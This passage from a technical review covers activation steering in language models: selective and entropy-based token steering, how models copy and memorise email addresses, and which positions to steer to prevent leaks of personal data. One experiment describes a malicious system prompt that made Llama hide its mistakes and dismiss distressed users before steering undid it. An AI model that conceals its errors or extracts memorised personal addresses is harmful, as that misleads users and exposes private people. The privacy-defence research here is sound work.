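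| Step-by-step arithmetic | 42.0% | 76.0% |
| Translation | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Refusing toxic requests | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Ornate vocabulary | 81.8% | 77.0% |

The arithmetic and translation results may not mean that particular tokens need steering, because the two methods differ in other ways too. The fixed method uses one strength for all layers, while the contextual one learns thousands of numbers per layer from example replies. That training can achieve a lot even without a meaningful direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering along a random direction with contextual strengths succeeded 72.4% of the time on average, compared with 65.1% for the probe's direction at a fixed strength. Hsu and colleagues also tried an earlier method that multiplies a fixed strength by a classifier's output, so that it steers mainly where the classifier detects a need. It did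 about as well as the fixed strength alone. The JSON experiment is better evidence that tokens can need different steering, because no single strength can satisfy that task.

### Correcting only the tokens that fall short

The threshold rule in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, which leaves a token alone if it already points far enough in the wanted direction, comes in two versions. Both compare the projection ρ = h · v, where v has length 1, with a threshold m from a classifier trained to separate good replies from bad ones. If ρ is below m, the first version moves the activation to a fixed target on the good side. The second adds

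2α(m − ρ)v

which at α = 1 reflects the activation across the threshold. With m = 2, a token at −1 moves to 5, a token at 1.9 moves only to 2.1, and a token at 3 stays where it is.

In the main test, a malicious system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to hide its mistakes or to dismiss people in distress, and steering had to undo the prompt's effect. Without steering, the model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty and 25 for compassion, compared with 93 and 81 under a benign system prompt.

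| Rule | Honesty, all tokens | Honesty, reply only | Compassion, all tokens | Compassion, reply only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same push at every token | 75 | 38 | 78 | 62 |
| Move to a target if below the threshold | 77 | 42 | 75 | 62 |
| Reflect if below the threshold | 62 | 42 | 71 | 62 |

The selective rules restored honesty and compassion no better than the even push, but they had milder side effects. The even push lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, while reflection preserved them best. In conversations of five to ten turns, the even push also produced the most repeated text and reflection the least.

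A rule like this is selective only if ordinary tokens are above the threshold. On Llama, the activations for neutral prompts were near or below the honesty threshold, so the method that moves tokens to a target changed many tokens that had nothing to do with honesty, and the model's general ability declined. Reflection changed these tokens less because it barely moves activations close to the threshold.

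All three rules lost much of their effect when they acted only on the reply, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte saw no substantial difference between steering the reply alone and steering the question as well. The malicious system prompt probably explains the difference. If the prompt tokens stay unedited, each new token of the reply still attends to the cached instruction to deceive, while the persona test had no opposing instruction. As in Yap's reply-only test, the strengths may also have been too low, since the three rules used the same values of α as for all tokens and the replies were still coherent.

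### A few decisions in a long solution

Worked solutions to maths problems are a natural place to look for tokens that matter more than others, because most of their tokens follow almost automatically from the text so far. One measure of this is the entropy of the model's prediction,

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over every possible next token. It is zero when the model is certain. In the reasoning texts that *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examines, about half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 and only a fifth had one above 0.672. High-entropy tokens often act as forks, from which the solution could continue in several ways.

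Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steered at points of this kind. They paired a base model with a "thinking" version of it, trained to reason at length, and ran both on the same text. They steered the base model only where the two predicted different next tokens. At those points, a small sparse autoencoder sorted the thinking model's activation into one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. They then added the vector for that kind of step to the base model, with a strength set by a small trained network.

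In the four pairs whose thinking model came from reinforcement learning, steering roughly 5–12% of tokens closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models on average. The largest base model rose from 69.5% to 95.5% on arithmetic word problems, close to the thinking model's 97.2%. The vectors worked less well in the four pairs whose thinking model had learned by imitating another model's solutions. Steering closed only 11% of the gap in those pairs, even though it was applied to 12–24% of tokens.

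Venhoff and colleagues also steered two of the reinforcement-learning pairs at random positions. Steering at the chosen positions had closed about 77% of the gap for both pairs. Steering at random ones closed 28% for the 32-billion-parameter pair and −8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, which did slightly worse than its unsteered base model. Position made a large difference, but they had trained the vectors to make the thinking model's next token more likely at points where the two models disagreed, so steering at random positions used the vectors where they weren't trained to work. The method also has to run the thinking model at every step to find where the base model is about to diverge from it.

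A few changed tokens might account for much of the improvement. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports that, in Qwen3-0.6B, a base model and a reasoning model disagree markedly on about 8% of output tokens. Many of these tokens concern planning and come early in the response. Letting the reasoning model choose a small number of them recovered much of its performance without activation steering.

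A model's own entropy can pick the positions without help from a second model. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, steer only where the entropy exceeds a threshold. For their smallest model the threshold is 1, which corresponds to a choice between about 2.7 equally likely tokens. They move the activation towards states that a trained probe associates with confidence, recompute the prediction, and let the model continue. They also tried edits of nearly the same size at other positions, on 500 competition maths problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

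| Tokens steered | Share of the solution | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High-entropy tokens | 1.1% | +1.8 points |
| Starts of reasoning steps | 1.4% | −0.4 points |
| Every token | 100% | −0.2 points |

The top two rows use about the same number of edits of about the same size, so the difference between them comes from where the edits fall. But the difference is small (a gain of 1.8 points is nine problems), and the comparison used a single probe. On the full set of 5,000 problems, with a smaller edit chosen on separate problems, steering fixed 134 answers and broke 86, a net gain of 0.96 points (p = 0.0015).

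### Why does steering random tokens work?

These results seem to conflict with a much cruder method. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, decide at random whether to steer each token:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + mᵢαv, where mᵢ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

They built v from sparse autoencoder features and used it to make continuations less toxic or to make them express fear or sadness. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity from steering all of them. For the two emotions, steering 70% of tokens achieved over 75% of the full effect. Perplexity and repetition, which are signs of damaged text, rose with the share of tokens steered.

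They set α once for each task, at the best value for full steering, and left it there as they lowered p. The results for Gemma 2 2B show how much the two kinds of task differ:

| Share of tokens actually steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

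One reading is that the choice of tokens matters little, because an edit at any token can influence later ones through the cache or the text. The other is that full steering supplies a far larger total dose (the number of steered tokens times the strength at each) than the task needs, so half the dose is enough. In that case, the choice of tokens could still matter when the dose is small.

The toxicity results suggest that not every token needs steering. Steering 87% of tokens instead of 49% added only 0.026 to the reduction in toxicity, while the gain in fear more than doubled. Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best strength tends to rise as the share of steered tokens falls, and they describe share and strength as substitutes. This supports the dose reading but does not show that all tokens are interchangeable, because a random half of the tokens includes about half of any decisive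 ones. If a reply has five decisive tokens, the chance of missing all of them is 1 in 32.

They also tested steering a block of up to 64 opening tokens, with one coin flip deciding whether to steer the whole block. At a flip probability of one half, this steered 26% of tokens and raised the probability of fear by 0.092. Steering 29% of tokens, scattered through the reply, raised it by 0.055. Scattered steering reduced toxicity more, however, by 0.193 compared with 0.108 for the block. The arrangement of the steered tokens may therefore matter, but the averages are hard to compare because half of the texts in the block condition received no steering.

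An experiment could separate the two readings by fixing the dose at a level where more steering still has a clear effect and varying only which tokens are steered. One condition would steer random tokens, another the same number of high-entropy tokens or branching points, and a third the same number from the rest. Similar results in all three would mean that the choice of tokens matters little. A clearly larger effect in the second would mean that a random half works because it includes enough of the important tokens. A further test would steer progressively fewer random tokens while raising the strength to keep the dose constant. If dose is what matters, the effect should stay about the same until the individual edits become large enough to damage the text. The number of steered tokens times the strength is only a rough measure of dose, since later tokens attend more to some tokens than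 to others.

Which tokens need steering may well depend on the task. Steering any of many tokens could work equally well to make a text fearful, but an error in a proof happens at a particular step, and steering a random token several lines later may do nothing to correct it.

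## Where does a model represent an email address?

Where a model represents an email address depends on how it got the address. An address in the prompt occupies identifiable tokens, and attention heads copy it into the reply one token at a time. An address memorised in training may appear nowhere in the prompt, so the model must rebuild it from its weights. Researchers have mostly looked for memorised addresses by layer or neuron, while the experiments that compare token positions used longer passages or simple facts instead.

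### One address, seven tokens

Take an invented person, Nora Velling, whose address is nora.velling@example.com. A model might split it into seven tokens:

| Token | Column that produces it | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| nora | the last token before the address | her first name, if the prompt gives it |
| . | nora | common formats for addresses |
| vel | . | her surname, if the prompt gives it |
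| ling | vel | her surname, or "vel" alone |
| @ | ling | the end of the surname |
| example | @ | her employer, or the popularity of a mail provider |
| .com | example | the domain so far |

In practice, the punctuation in an email address may not get its own token. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024), a paper on removing such strings from models, gives the example lewis.david@email.com, which becomes "le", "wis", ".d", "avid", "@email" and ".com". The full stop shares a token with the "d" of "david", and the @ sign shares one with "email", so an edit cannot always target the punctuation alone.

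The probability that a model writes the whole address is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Suppose the prompt names Nora and the seven probabilities are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.99, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.98. Their product is about 0.028, so the model would write her address about once in 35 attempts, even if it had never seen the address before. Most of the uncertainty comes from the opening token, the punctuation after it, and the domain.

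If her address were nv4471@example.com, a model could infer only the initials from her name. If it guessed the four digits at random, it would be right once in 10,000 attempts. Everyone at the same organisation shares the domain and the general format, but the part before the @ sign identifies the person. When her name does not determine that part, the model has to copy it or remember it.

### Copying an address from the prompt

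Suppose the prompt contains Nora's address and the user asks for it. Once the model has begun to write it, induction heads can supply the rest. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines these attention heads by two properties. They attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current text, and they make that token more likely to come next. Each works together with a head in an earlier layer:

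1. While the model processes the prompt, the earlier head copies information about each token into the next column. The column of "ling" then also records that "vel" came before it.
2. The model writes "vel" in its reply. In that column, the induction head's query matches the key at "ling" in the prompt, because of that record.
3. The head carries the value from "ling" to the reply and raises the logit of "ling".
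4. The model writes "ling", and the same process then yields "@".

The model therefore reads from a different prompt position for each token it copies, so no single position needs to hold the whole address. An edit at "ling" in the prompt may corrupt the copied surname, but it leaves the keys and values at "nora" unchanged, because attention is causal and "nora" comes earlier.

A standard test for this mechanism uses random tokens, which a model cannot predict without copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a version where a random sequence appears twice. A head's induction score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Heads that score above 0.3 count as induction heads. The string nv4471 is close to such a sequence.

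The first token of the address is harder to explain, because the model has not yet written any part of the address to match and has to find it from the request. Research on retrieval heads deals with this case more directly. In the usual test, a researcher hides a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model a question that the sentence answers. According to *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a head copies a token when the model writes that token while the head attends to it more than to any other. The head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copies. A head that copied five of the seven tokens in Nora's address would score 0.71.

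*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found a small number of retrieval heads in every model family it tested, which were Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral. *DySCO* (2026) puts them at under 5% of all heads. Masking the top retrieval heads in a version of Llama 2 7B made it invent answers, while masking random other heads had no effect on the test. However, the score used to identify retrieval heads rewards exact copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that find a relevant passage by its meaning. The first token of an address may depend on those heads.

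*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy text exactly, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word and matter for translation and loose copying. Concept induction heads could help with "Velling" as a name but would be of little use for nv4471, where every character has to be right.

A prompt may contain the same address several times, for example in a quoted email thread, or several addresses that begin with "nora". *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined which earlier occurrence of a token copying heads copy from. A simple rule that picks the occurrence with the longest matching text before it agreed with the heads only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the rule and the heads differed and the heads were right. In those cases, the occurrence the heads copied from usually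 shared no preceding token with the current text, and it was usually not the most recent one. So although a text search can find every copy of an address in a prompt, it cannot reliably predict which copy the model will read.

These experiments used random sequences, hidden sentences and ordinary text, so applying their results to email addresses is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for the later tokens of an address, which the model must copy exactly, but less safe for the first token.

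### Did the model memorise the address or guess it?

If an address is not in the prompt, it matters whether the model has stored the address at all. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in 32 languages on three models with public training data, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They scored each address from 0 to 1 for how much of it a model could take from the prompt, using the longest string that the address and the prompt share. With Nora's name in the prompt, nora.velling would score high and nv4471 low.

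The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the addresses when given the 100 tokens that came before each one in its training data. The average overlap was 0.90 for these addresses and 0.50 for the ones it got wrong. The model recovered almost none with an overlap below 0.5. Prompts built around a person's name, without the original text, produced 172 correct addresses, or 0.06% of attempts, and 143 of them were at gmail.com. In those 143, the part before the @ sign overlapped with the name by 0.95 on average.

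A high overlap shows that the model could have guessed an address, but it doesn't prove that it did. Addresses outside the training data provide better evidence of guessing. At a given overlap, the model assigned them about the same probability as addresses it had trained on.

Some addresses are more clearly memorised. Ashuach and colleagues began with 15,000 passages that another model was known to reproduce word for word. The passages came from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and contained 1,631 email addresses. Given the text before each address, Llama 3 8B reproduced 205 of them and GPT-J reproduced 288. Llama reproduced none of the 357 phone numbers in the same passages. Because the passages were already known to be easy to memorise, these counts are weak evidence of how often models memorise addresses in general.

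Even in these cases, the model seems to combine guessing with memory. Many of the addresses come from copyright notices that give the owner's name just before the address. After Ashuach and colleagues edited the model to remove an address, it often wrote another built from the same name, sometimes at a different but plausible domain. The edit removed a particular string but not the model's knowledge of how people form addresses.

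A model's representations of different people's addresses may also share parts. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) studied addresses that a model began to reveal only after further training on other data. Among people with the same first name, a simple classifier predicted whose address the model would reveal, with 93.7% precision and 87.4% recall. The classifier used the text fragments each address shared with the new data, and counts of surnames and domains. This is evidence against the idea that a model stores each address as a separate record.

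### Which layers carry the address?

Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B on the Enron emails, a public collection of the former energy company's messages. They then prompted the models for people's addresses with text such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is". Gemma gave the correct address for 5.15% of 13,200 prompts.

To choose a layer to edit, they trained a probe at each of Gemma's 26 layers to distinguish texts with an email address from texts without one. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each text, so the probe results can be used to compare layers but not token positions.

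| Layer | 0 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 92.9% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 93.4% | 91.5% |

Layer 9 scored highest, but scores were nearly the same across layers. With about 8,400 texts held out for testing, each score has a margin of error of roughly half a point, so the lead over layer 5 could be due to chance. The task is also easy, since the @ sign alone identifies most addresses. A probe can succeed without any information about whose address it is.

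Frikha and colleagues offer a second reason for choosing layer 9. When they replaced the activations at that layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the model leaked as many addresses as before. Doing the same at layer 20 reduced leaks to 3.27%. They conclude that layer 9 represents the addresses best. But a less accurate reconstruction at layer 20 would also reduce leaks, even if the original activations there carried as much information.

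The autoencoder at layer 9 had 65,536 features, of which 512 could be active at a time. To find those related to addresses, Frikha and colleagues ran 1,538 Enron texts through the model, recorded the features from the first token of each address to its last, and ranked them by strength. They did not compare these tokens with others, so features that are strong throughout a text would also rank highly. They had to edit about 1,000 features to stop nearly all the leaks, which suggests that the addresses do not depend on a small set of features. They made these edits only at the latest token, reasoning that it matters most for the next word, and report no test of other positions.

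A feature's label can also mislead. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such features, lists one in GPT-2 small whose automatically generated label mentions "email addresses or sensitive information", but the tokens it promotes most are closing square brackets. This is probably because many websites display the text "[email protected]" in place of a hidden address. If so, the feature responds to pages where the address is missing, and steering with it would mostly produce brackets.

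Other measurements point to later layers. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) used 10,000 prompts that led Phi-2, a model with 32 layers, to write a person's name. It applied the model's final output step to the activations at each layer, which converts them into probabilities for the next token. The first token of the name began to gain probability only at about layer 20. This is compatible with the result for Gemma because the two methods measure different things, and a model can represent early on that a text involves email addresses but determine which name to write much later.

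Evidence on memorised text in general is just as divided. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites one study that links memorisation to the lower layers and another in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced memorisation.

### Neurons that promote its tokens

Ashuach and colleagues searched for individual neurons in the MLPs. A layer's MLP output is a weighted sum,

MLP output = Σⱼ aⱼnⱼ

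where aⱼ is how strongly neuron j fires and nⱼ is a fixed vector that belongs to that neuron. Multiplying nⱼ by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final activation into logits, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "vel" has one of the highest scores for a neuron, that neuron makes "vel" more likely whenever it fires.

For each token they wanted to remove, they kept the layers whose MLP output ranked it highly. In each of these layers of Llama 3 8B, they took the 1,000 neurons that fired most strongly on the prompt and edited up to 45 that most promoted the token. On GPT-J, using both criteria scored 75.2 out of 100 for removing the chosen addresses while leaving others intact. The score was 68.8 when neurons were chosen only by how strongly they fired, 22.4 when chosen only by how much they promoted the token, and 0 when chosen at random. Apparently, many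 neurons promote a given fragment of a name, but few of them are active when the model is about to write the address.

They edited only two tokens of each address, since a model that gets one token wrong has not revealed the address. Their tests on GPT-J show that the choice of tokens makes a difference:

| Tokens edited | Score |
|---|---|
| Rarest | 75.2 |
| Random | 72.0 |
| First | 65.6 |
| Most frequent | 55.6 |

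This fits the idea that the rare fragments of a name carry most of the identifying information. The small lead over random tokens is less surprising than it looks, because two random tokens from a short address will often include a rare one. Their measure of rarity is also rough, since they used each token's number in the vocabulary, and higher numbers only tend to belong to rarer tokens. In their example, the highest number belongs to "@email", which they had to exclude by hand as part of a common domain.

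In *REVS*, "first" and "rarest" refer to tokens the model is about to write. Ashuach and colleagues measured the neurons at the positions where the model predicts those tokens, and did not compare them with earlier positions in the prompt. Their edits change the model's weights, so the edits apply at every position.

They wanted to compare *REVS* with an existing editing method that targets the subject of a fact, in line with Meng and colleagues' finding that facts gather at the last token of a name. The comparison was difficult because many of the memorised addresses had no subject. In one example, a request to reply by email leads straight into the address without naming anyone. The same address can also follow several different sentences. For such prompts, there may be no name token to look at.

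Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, also used the Enron emails. They trained masks that switch off neurons in two small GPT-Neo models and traced personal information mainly to neurons in the MLPs. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) used gradients instead, and separated neurons that contribute to leaks in every language from those that contribute in only one. *PATCH* (2025) looked for the circuits, or connected sets of components, behind leaks of names, locations and race. None of these methods identifies the tokens at which the neurons or circuits act.

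### Which tokens bring a memory back?

The closest evidence on token positions comes from longer memorised passages. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found 442 passages for which GPT-Neo 125M, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They then tried replacing each of the first 50 tokens, one at a time, with a random token. In one passage, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the opening, reduced the number of correct tokens from 50 to 5.

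That figure counts correct tokens only up to the first mistake, so the model may have remembered some of the later ones too. The example was also not typical. On average, tokens near the end of the opening mattered most, and memorised passages were harder to disrupt than others. Stoehr and colleagues also found an attention head in a low layer that attends mainly to rare words, which may help the model recognise a passage. But replacing a word changes the activations at its own position and every later one, so the test shows which words the memory depends on but not where the information is when the model uses it.

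In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) trained small Pythia models to memorise particular sequences. They then replaced activations at one opening token and layer at a time with activations from random text, and checked whether the next memorised token changed.

Many tokens did not depend on any single activation in the opening, and a smaller share of later tokens did. Some depended on grammar instead. For example, a closing bracket depended on its matching open bracket. In sequences with no clear structure, tokens depended on more of the opening, especially its rarer words. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single activation in the opening encodes the whole sequence.

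Their test replaces one activation at a time, so it misses information that two tokens both carry. Some tokens that seemed independent of the opening may have had a second source for the same information.

A second experiment avoids this problem by testing what a single activation can add. Huang and colleagues copied activations from a model that had memorised a sequence into an almost identical model that had not. Copying one activation could make the second model produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. The second model also predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly without any edit. In an email address, the @ sign and ".com" would probably be among them.

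Starting a memorised passage may also require mechanisms that continuing it does not. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) found that circuits able to start a passage could also continue it, but some circuits could only continue it. If addresses work the same way, the column before "nora" or "nv" may matter more than the columns after it.

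For an address that the model ties to a person's name, experiments on facts may be a better guide. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) patched activations in models that had learned new facts through fine-tuning. The information was closely tied to the mention of the fact's subject, with a weaker signal at the end of the text. Patching the marker at the start of the text did no better than patching a random position. For the prompt "The email address of Nora Velling is", this suggests testing "ling" and "is" first, then each token of the address as the model writes it. These positions are only a hypothesis, because a fact with a one-word answer is much simpler than a seven-token address.

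### Knowing that an address is private

A model that has access to Nora's address may still need to judge whether to give it to the person asking. In April 2026, Wang, Xiong and Shu looked for this judgement in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*). They drew on the theory of contextual integrity, under which privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its context. For example, a doctor may discuss a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with friends.

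They described such situations to the models in prompts that ended just before a verdict on whether the practice was acceptable, and trained a probe at each layer on the last token's activation. They then tested the probes on a separate privacy benchmark. The probability that a probe ranked a random acceptable case above a random unacceptable one rose from 0.56 in the early layers to 0.84 in the later ones. Guessing would give 0.5. A single direction, computed without labels, reached only 0.43, and three directions together reached 0.77.

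Wang and colleagues also varied three factors separately, with five possible values each: the type of information, who receives it, and the terms on which it was given. A classifier could identify a factor's value almost perfectly from that factor's own directions, but only at the chance rate of 20% from another factor's directions. This shows that the models represent the three factors separately. It is weaker evidence that they represent privacy norms, because the prompt states each value, and a classifier that distinguishes "a journalist" from "a family member" may only be detecting those words.

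The models often disclosed private information anyway. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios, only half of which called for secrecy. On the benchmark's own role-plays, the four models leaked in 24–39% of cases. Wang and colleagues describe this as a gap between what the models represent and what they do, but part of the gap may come from the prompts. The probe was applied to activations from models that were about to give a verdict on privacy, while in the role-plays the models were answering a curious colleague. A model may not form the same judgement when it isn't asked for one.

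The probe used only the last token of each prompt, so the study does not show whether the judgement is also present at the tokens that name the recipient or the secret. The study also does not locate the secret itself. Editing the judgement could make a model withhold Nora's address without removing it from the prompt or the weights, so a different request might still get the model to reveal it.

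## Which positions must be steered to keep an email address out of the output?

The way models copy text suggests steering the positions where the model is about to write each part of the address, which lie at the end of the prompt and in the reply. These should be more dependable than the tokens that spell the address in the prompt. This is only a prediction, because no published experiment appears to have compared different sets of positions on email addresses, although several defences against leaks each steer one set and give indirect evidence.

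### Four sets of positions

Suppose a prompt gives Nora Velling's address, nora.velling@example.com, and asks how to contact her. The model replies "Write to nora.velling@example.com". With the address split into the same seven tokens as before, from "nora" to ".com", one could steer any of these sets:

| Set | Tokens steered | Address tokens in the reply that come from a steered position |
|---|---|---|
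| Address tokens | The seven tokens of the address in the prompt | 0 of 7 |
| Last prompt token | The reply marker | 0 of 7 |
| Reply tokens | "Write", "to" and the address as the model writes it | 7 of 7 |
| All tokens | The whole prompt and reply | 7 of 7 |

The model produces each token in the column before it, which explains the last column. It produces "Write" at the reply marker, "nora" at "to", and ".com" at "example". Steering at the final ".com" can't affect the address because the model has already produced it.

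### What the mechanism predicts

These predictions assume a vector that makes email addresses less likely, added at a layer in the middle of the model.

Steering the address tokens in the prompt would probably be unreliable. It adds the same vector to all seven activations, which may make them less typical of an address, but "vel" and "ling" still differ from each other as before, and copying heads carry that difference to the reply. Steering could also make the heads attend to these tokens less, but a head that copies exact text may give most of its attention to one token, which makes it hard to divert. If a head gives "ling" 90% of its attention, dividing that token's weight by 7.4 (c = −2 in the earlier formula) still leaves it with 55%.

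The edit can also miss other copies of the information. Later tokens in the prompt may have picked up part of the address before the edited layer, as commas can pick up sentiment, and a quoted email thread may repeat the whole address. Even if the edit garbles every copy, the model could infer nora.velling from her name, though not nv4471. Replacing the seven activations with those of a neutral word at an early layer should work better than adding a vector, but deleting the address from the prompt would be simpler.

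An address in the prompt may also be harder to suppress than a memorised one. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) tried to suppress the mechanism for recalling memorised text and, separately, the one for repeating text already in the context. Repetition needed a stronger intervention, and some remained even then. The intervention also made the model worse at predicting some ordinary text, because ordinary text contains repetition too.

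Steering only the last prompt token, the reply marker, should work when it changes what kind of reply the model gives. A model that opens with "Sorry" may never output the address. But if the reply still begins "Write to", the position of "to" can attend to the unedited address in the cache, where the only steered entry is the one at the reply marker. Protection should therefore be weakest when the address comes late in a long, otherwise helpful reply, and stronger when the reply begins with the address, because the model then predicts "nora" directly from the steered position.

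Steering the reply tokens can lower the probability of each token in the address as the model generates it, and these probabilities multiply. Suppose the model copies each of the seven tokens with probability 0.99, so the whole address has a probability of 0.93. If steering lowers each token's probability to 0.7, the probability of the whole address falls to 0.08. Lowering only the first token's probability to 0.7 leaves the whole address at 0.66, and reaching 0.08 through that token alone would require lowering its probability below 0.09. This advantage disappears if the model always outputs the most probable token, because a token with probability 0.7 is still the most probable.

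Steering must also start before the address does. If it starts at "nora", her first name is already in the reply, and if it starts at "@", so is the whole part that identifies her. It is hard to know in advance where a reply will mention an address, so the practical choices are to steer every reply token or to use a detector to tell when an address is coming.

Steering all tokens should suppress the address most and do the most damage to other abilities. The effects of steering smaller sets don't simply add up, though, because steering every token shifts all the keys together and would lose most of the benefit that steering only the address tokens gets from diverting attention. Steering all tokens also requires a lower strength at each one. For a copied address, it may therefore work little better than steering the reply alone. The exception is when the prompt contains an instruction to reveal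 the address, since reply-only steering would leave that instruction intact in the cache.

If the model memorised the address in training, the prompt contains no address tokens to steer, and the closest substitute is the person's name. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studies questions with several correct answers, found that attention contributes most at the last token in the middle layers, apparently by moving information about the subject there. Steering the name after those layers would be too late, but steering the newest token could still work.

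### Steering the newest token at every step

Frikha and colleagues' defence comes closest to the reply-token set. They edit layer 9 at the newest token, which is first the last token of the prompt and then each token of the reply. Their prompts lead straight into an email address that the model learned through fine-tuning, so the edit covers every position that produces part of the address.

They tried two kinds of edit on the features of their sparse autoencoder. One sets the features most active on email addresses to zero, and the other adds a steering vector, but only to features that are already active. They took this vector from a probe trained on all features, a probe trained on the most active ones, or a difference in means. They also made the same edits directly to the activations, without the autoencoder. To measure how much the edits hurt the model's general performance, they averaged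 its accuracy over three question sets covering science, general knowledge and physical common sense. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Edit | Leaks, with SAE | Accuracy, with SAE | Leaks, without SAE | Accuracy, without SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52% | 5.15% | 58.77% |
| Set 1,000 features to zero | 0.03% | 58.25% | 2.83% | 58.07% |
| Set 2,000 features to zero | 0.01% | 58.05% | 0.01% | 55.40% |
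| Probe vector, strength −300 | 0.00% | 57.96% | 0.02% | 56.68% |
| Probe vector on top features, strength −300 | 0.00% | 58.19% | 0.03% | 58.07% |
| Difference in means, strength −200 | 0.00% | 56.60% | 0.00% | 57.25% |

Setting 1,000 features to zero reduced the number of leaked addresses from about 680 to four, and accuracy hardly changed. The autoencoder helped most with this kind of edit. It made little difference to the best steering vector, and the difference-in-means vector preserved more accuracy without it. In Llama 2 7B, setting 2,000 features to zero also stopped the leaks. Steering stopped them too, but lowered accuracy more.

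The probe vector depended more on having enough data than setting features to zero did. When Frikha and colleagues built the vector from 1% of their examples, 2.52% of prompts still produced the address, compared with none when they used all the examples at the same strength. With 1% of the examples, setting features to zero reduced that figure to 0.05%.

These results support the prediction that steering the positions that produce an address is enough, at least for an address that comes immediately after the prompt. Every edit used the newest token, so the results do not show whether steering other positions would have failed. In addition, an output counted as a leak only if it contained the expected address, so a near miss built from the same name would count as safe. Ashuach and colleagues often saw such near misses after their own edits.

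The vectors distinguish text with email addresses from text without them, so they probably suppress public addresses along with private ones. The three accuracy tests wouldn't reveal this, since they don't include requests for addresses.

### Features that detect an address may not write one

A feature that is active on email addresses may be a poor target for steering, because it might only detect that an address is present. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which are closely tied to the tokens that activate them, from output features, which make the model write particular tokens.

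They give each feature two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that rank highest when the feature's direction is passed through the model's final output step.

- The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on one of those 20 tokens.
- The output score measures what happens when they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They take the best-ranked of the 20 tokens and compute P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability. The score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it.

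One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model mostly repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", and only rarely write "primary" itself. A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it at a suitable strength produced fluent sentences about hair.

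An email feature could behave like the "primary" feature. Amplifying an input feature for "@" might make the model write a domain name, because one usually follows "@". Subtracting the feature at "@" would not stop the model from writing "@", which is predicted at the previous position, "ling". To suppress "@" itself, one would look for an output feature that is active at "ling".

In samples of 100 features per layer, features in the first half of the model typically had high input scores, and those in the last third typically had high output scores. Features in the layers between scored low on both. Choosing features by output score also improved steering. On AxBench, SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.293 without selection and 0.546 when Arad and colleagues kept only those with an output score of at least 0.1. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.387 to 0.470. These gains are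 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold because they compare their results with the lower scores that AxBench originally reported.

Frikha and colleagues edited features from layer 9 of 26, where input features should be common. They selected these features at the tokens of an address, which leaves out the position that produces the first token. Yet setting enough of them to zero stopped nearly all the leaks. This is consistent with the distinction between input and output features, because an output score measures what a feature promotes when amplified, not what the model loses without it. Removing features that activate on a request for an email address could stop the model from answering the request, even if none of them promotes any part of the address.

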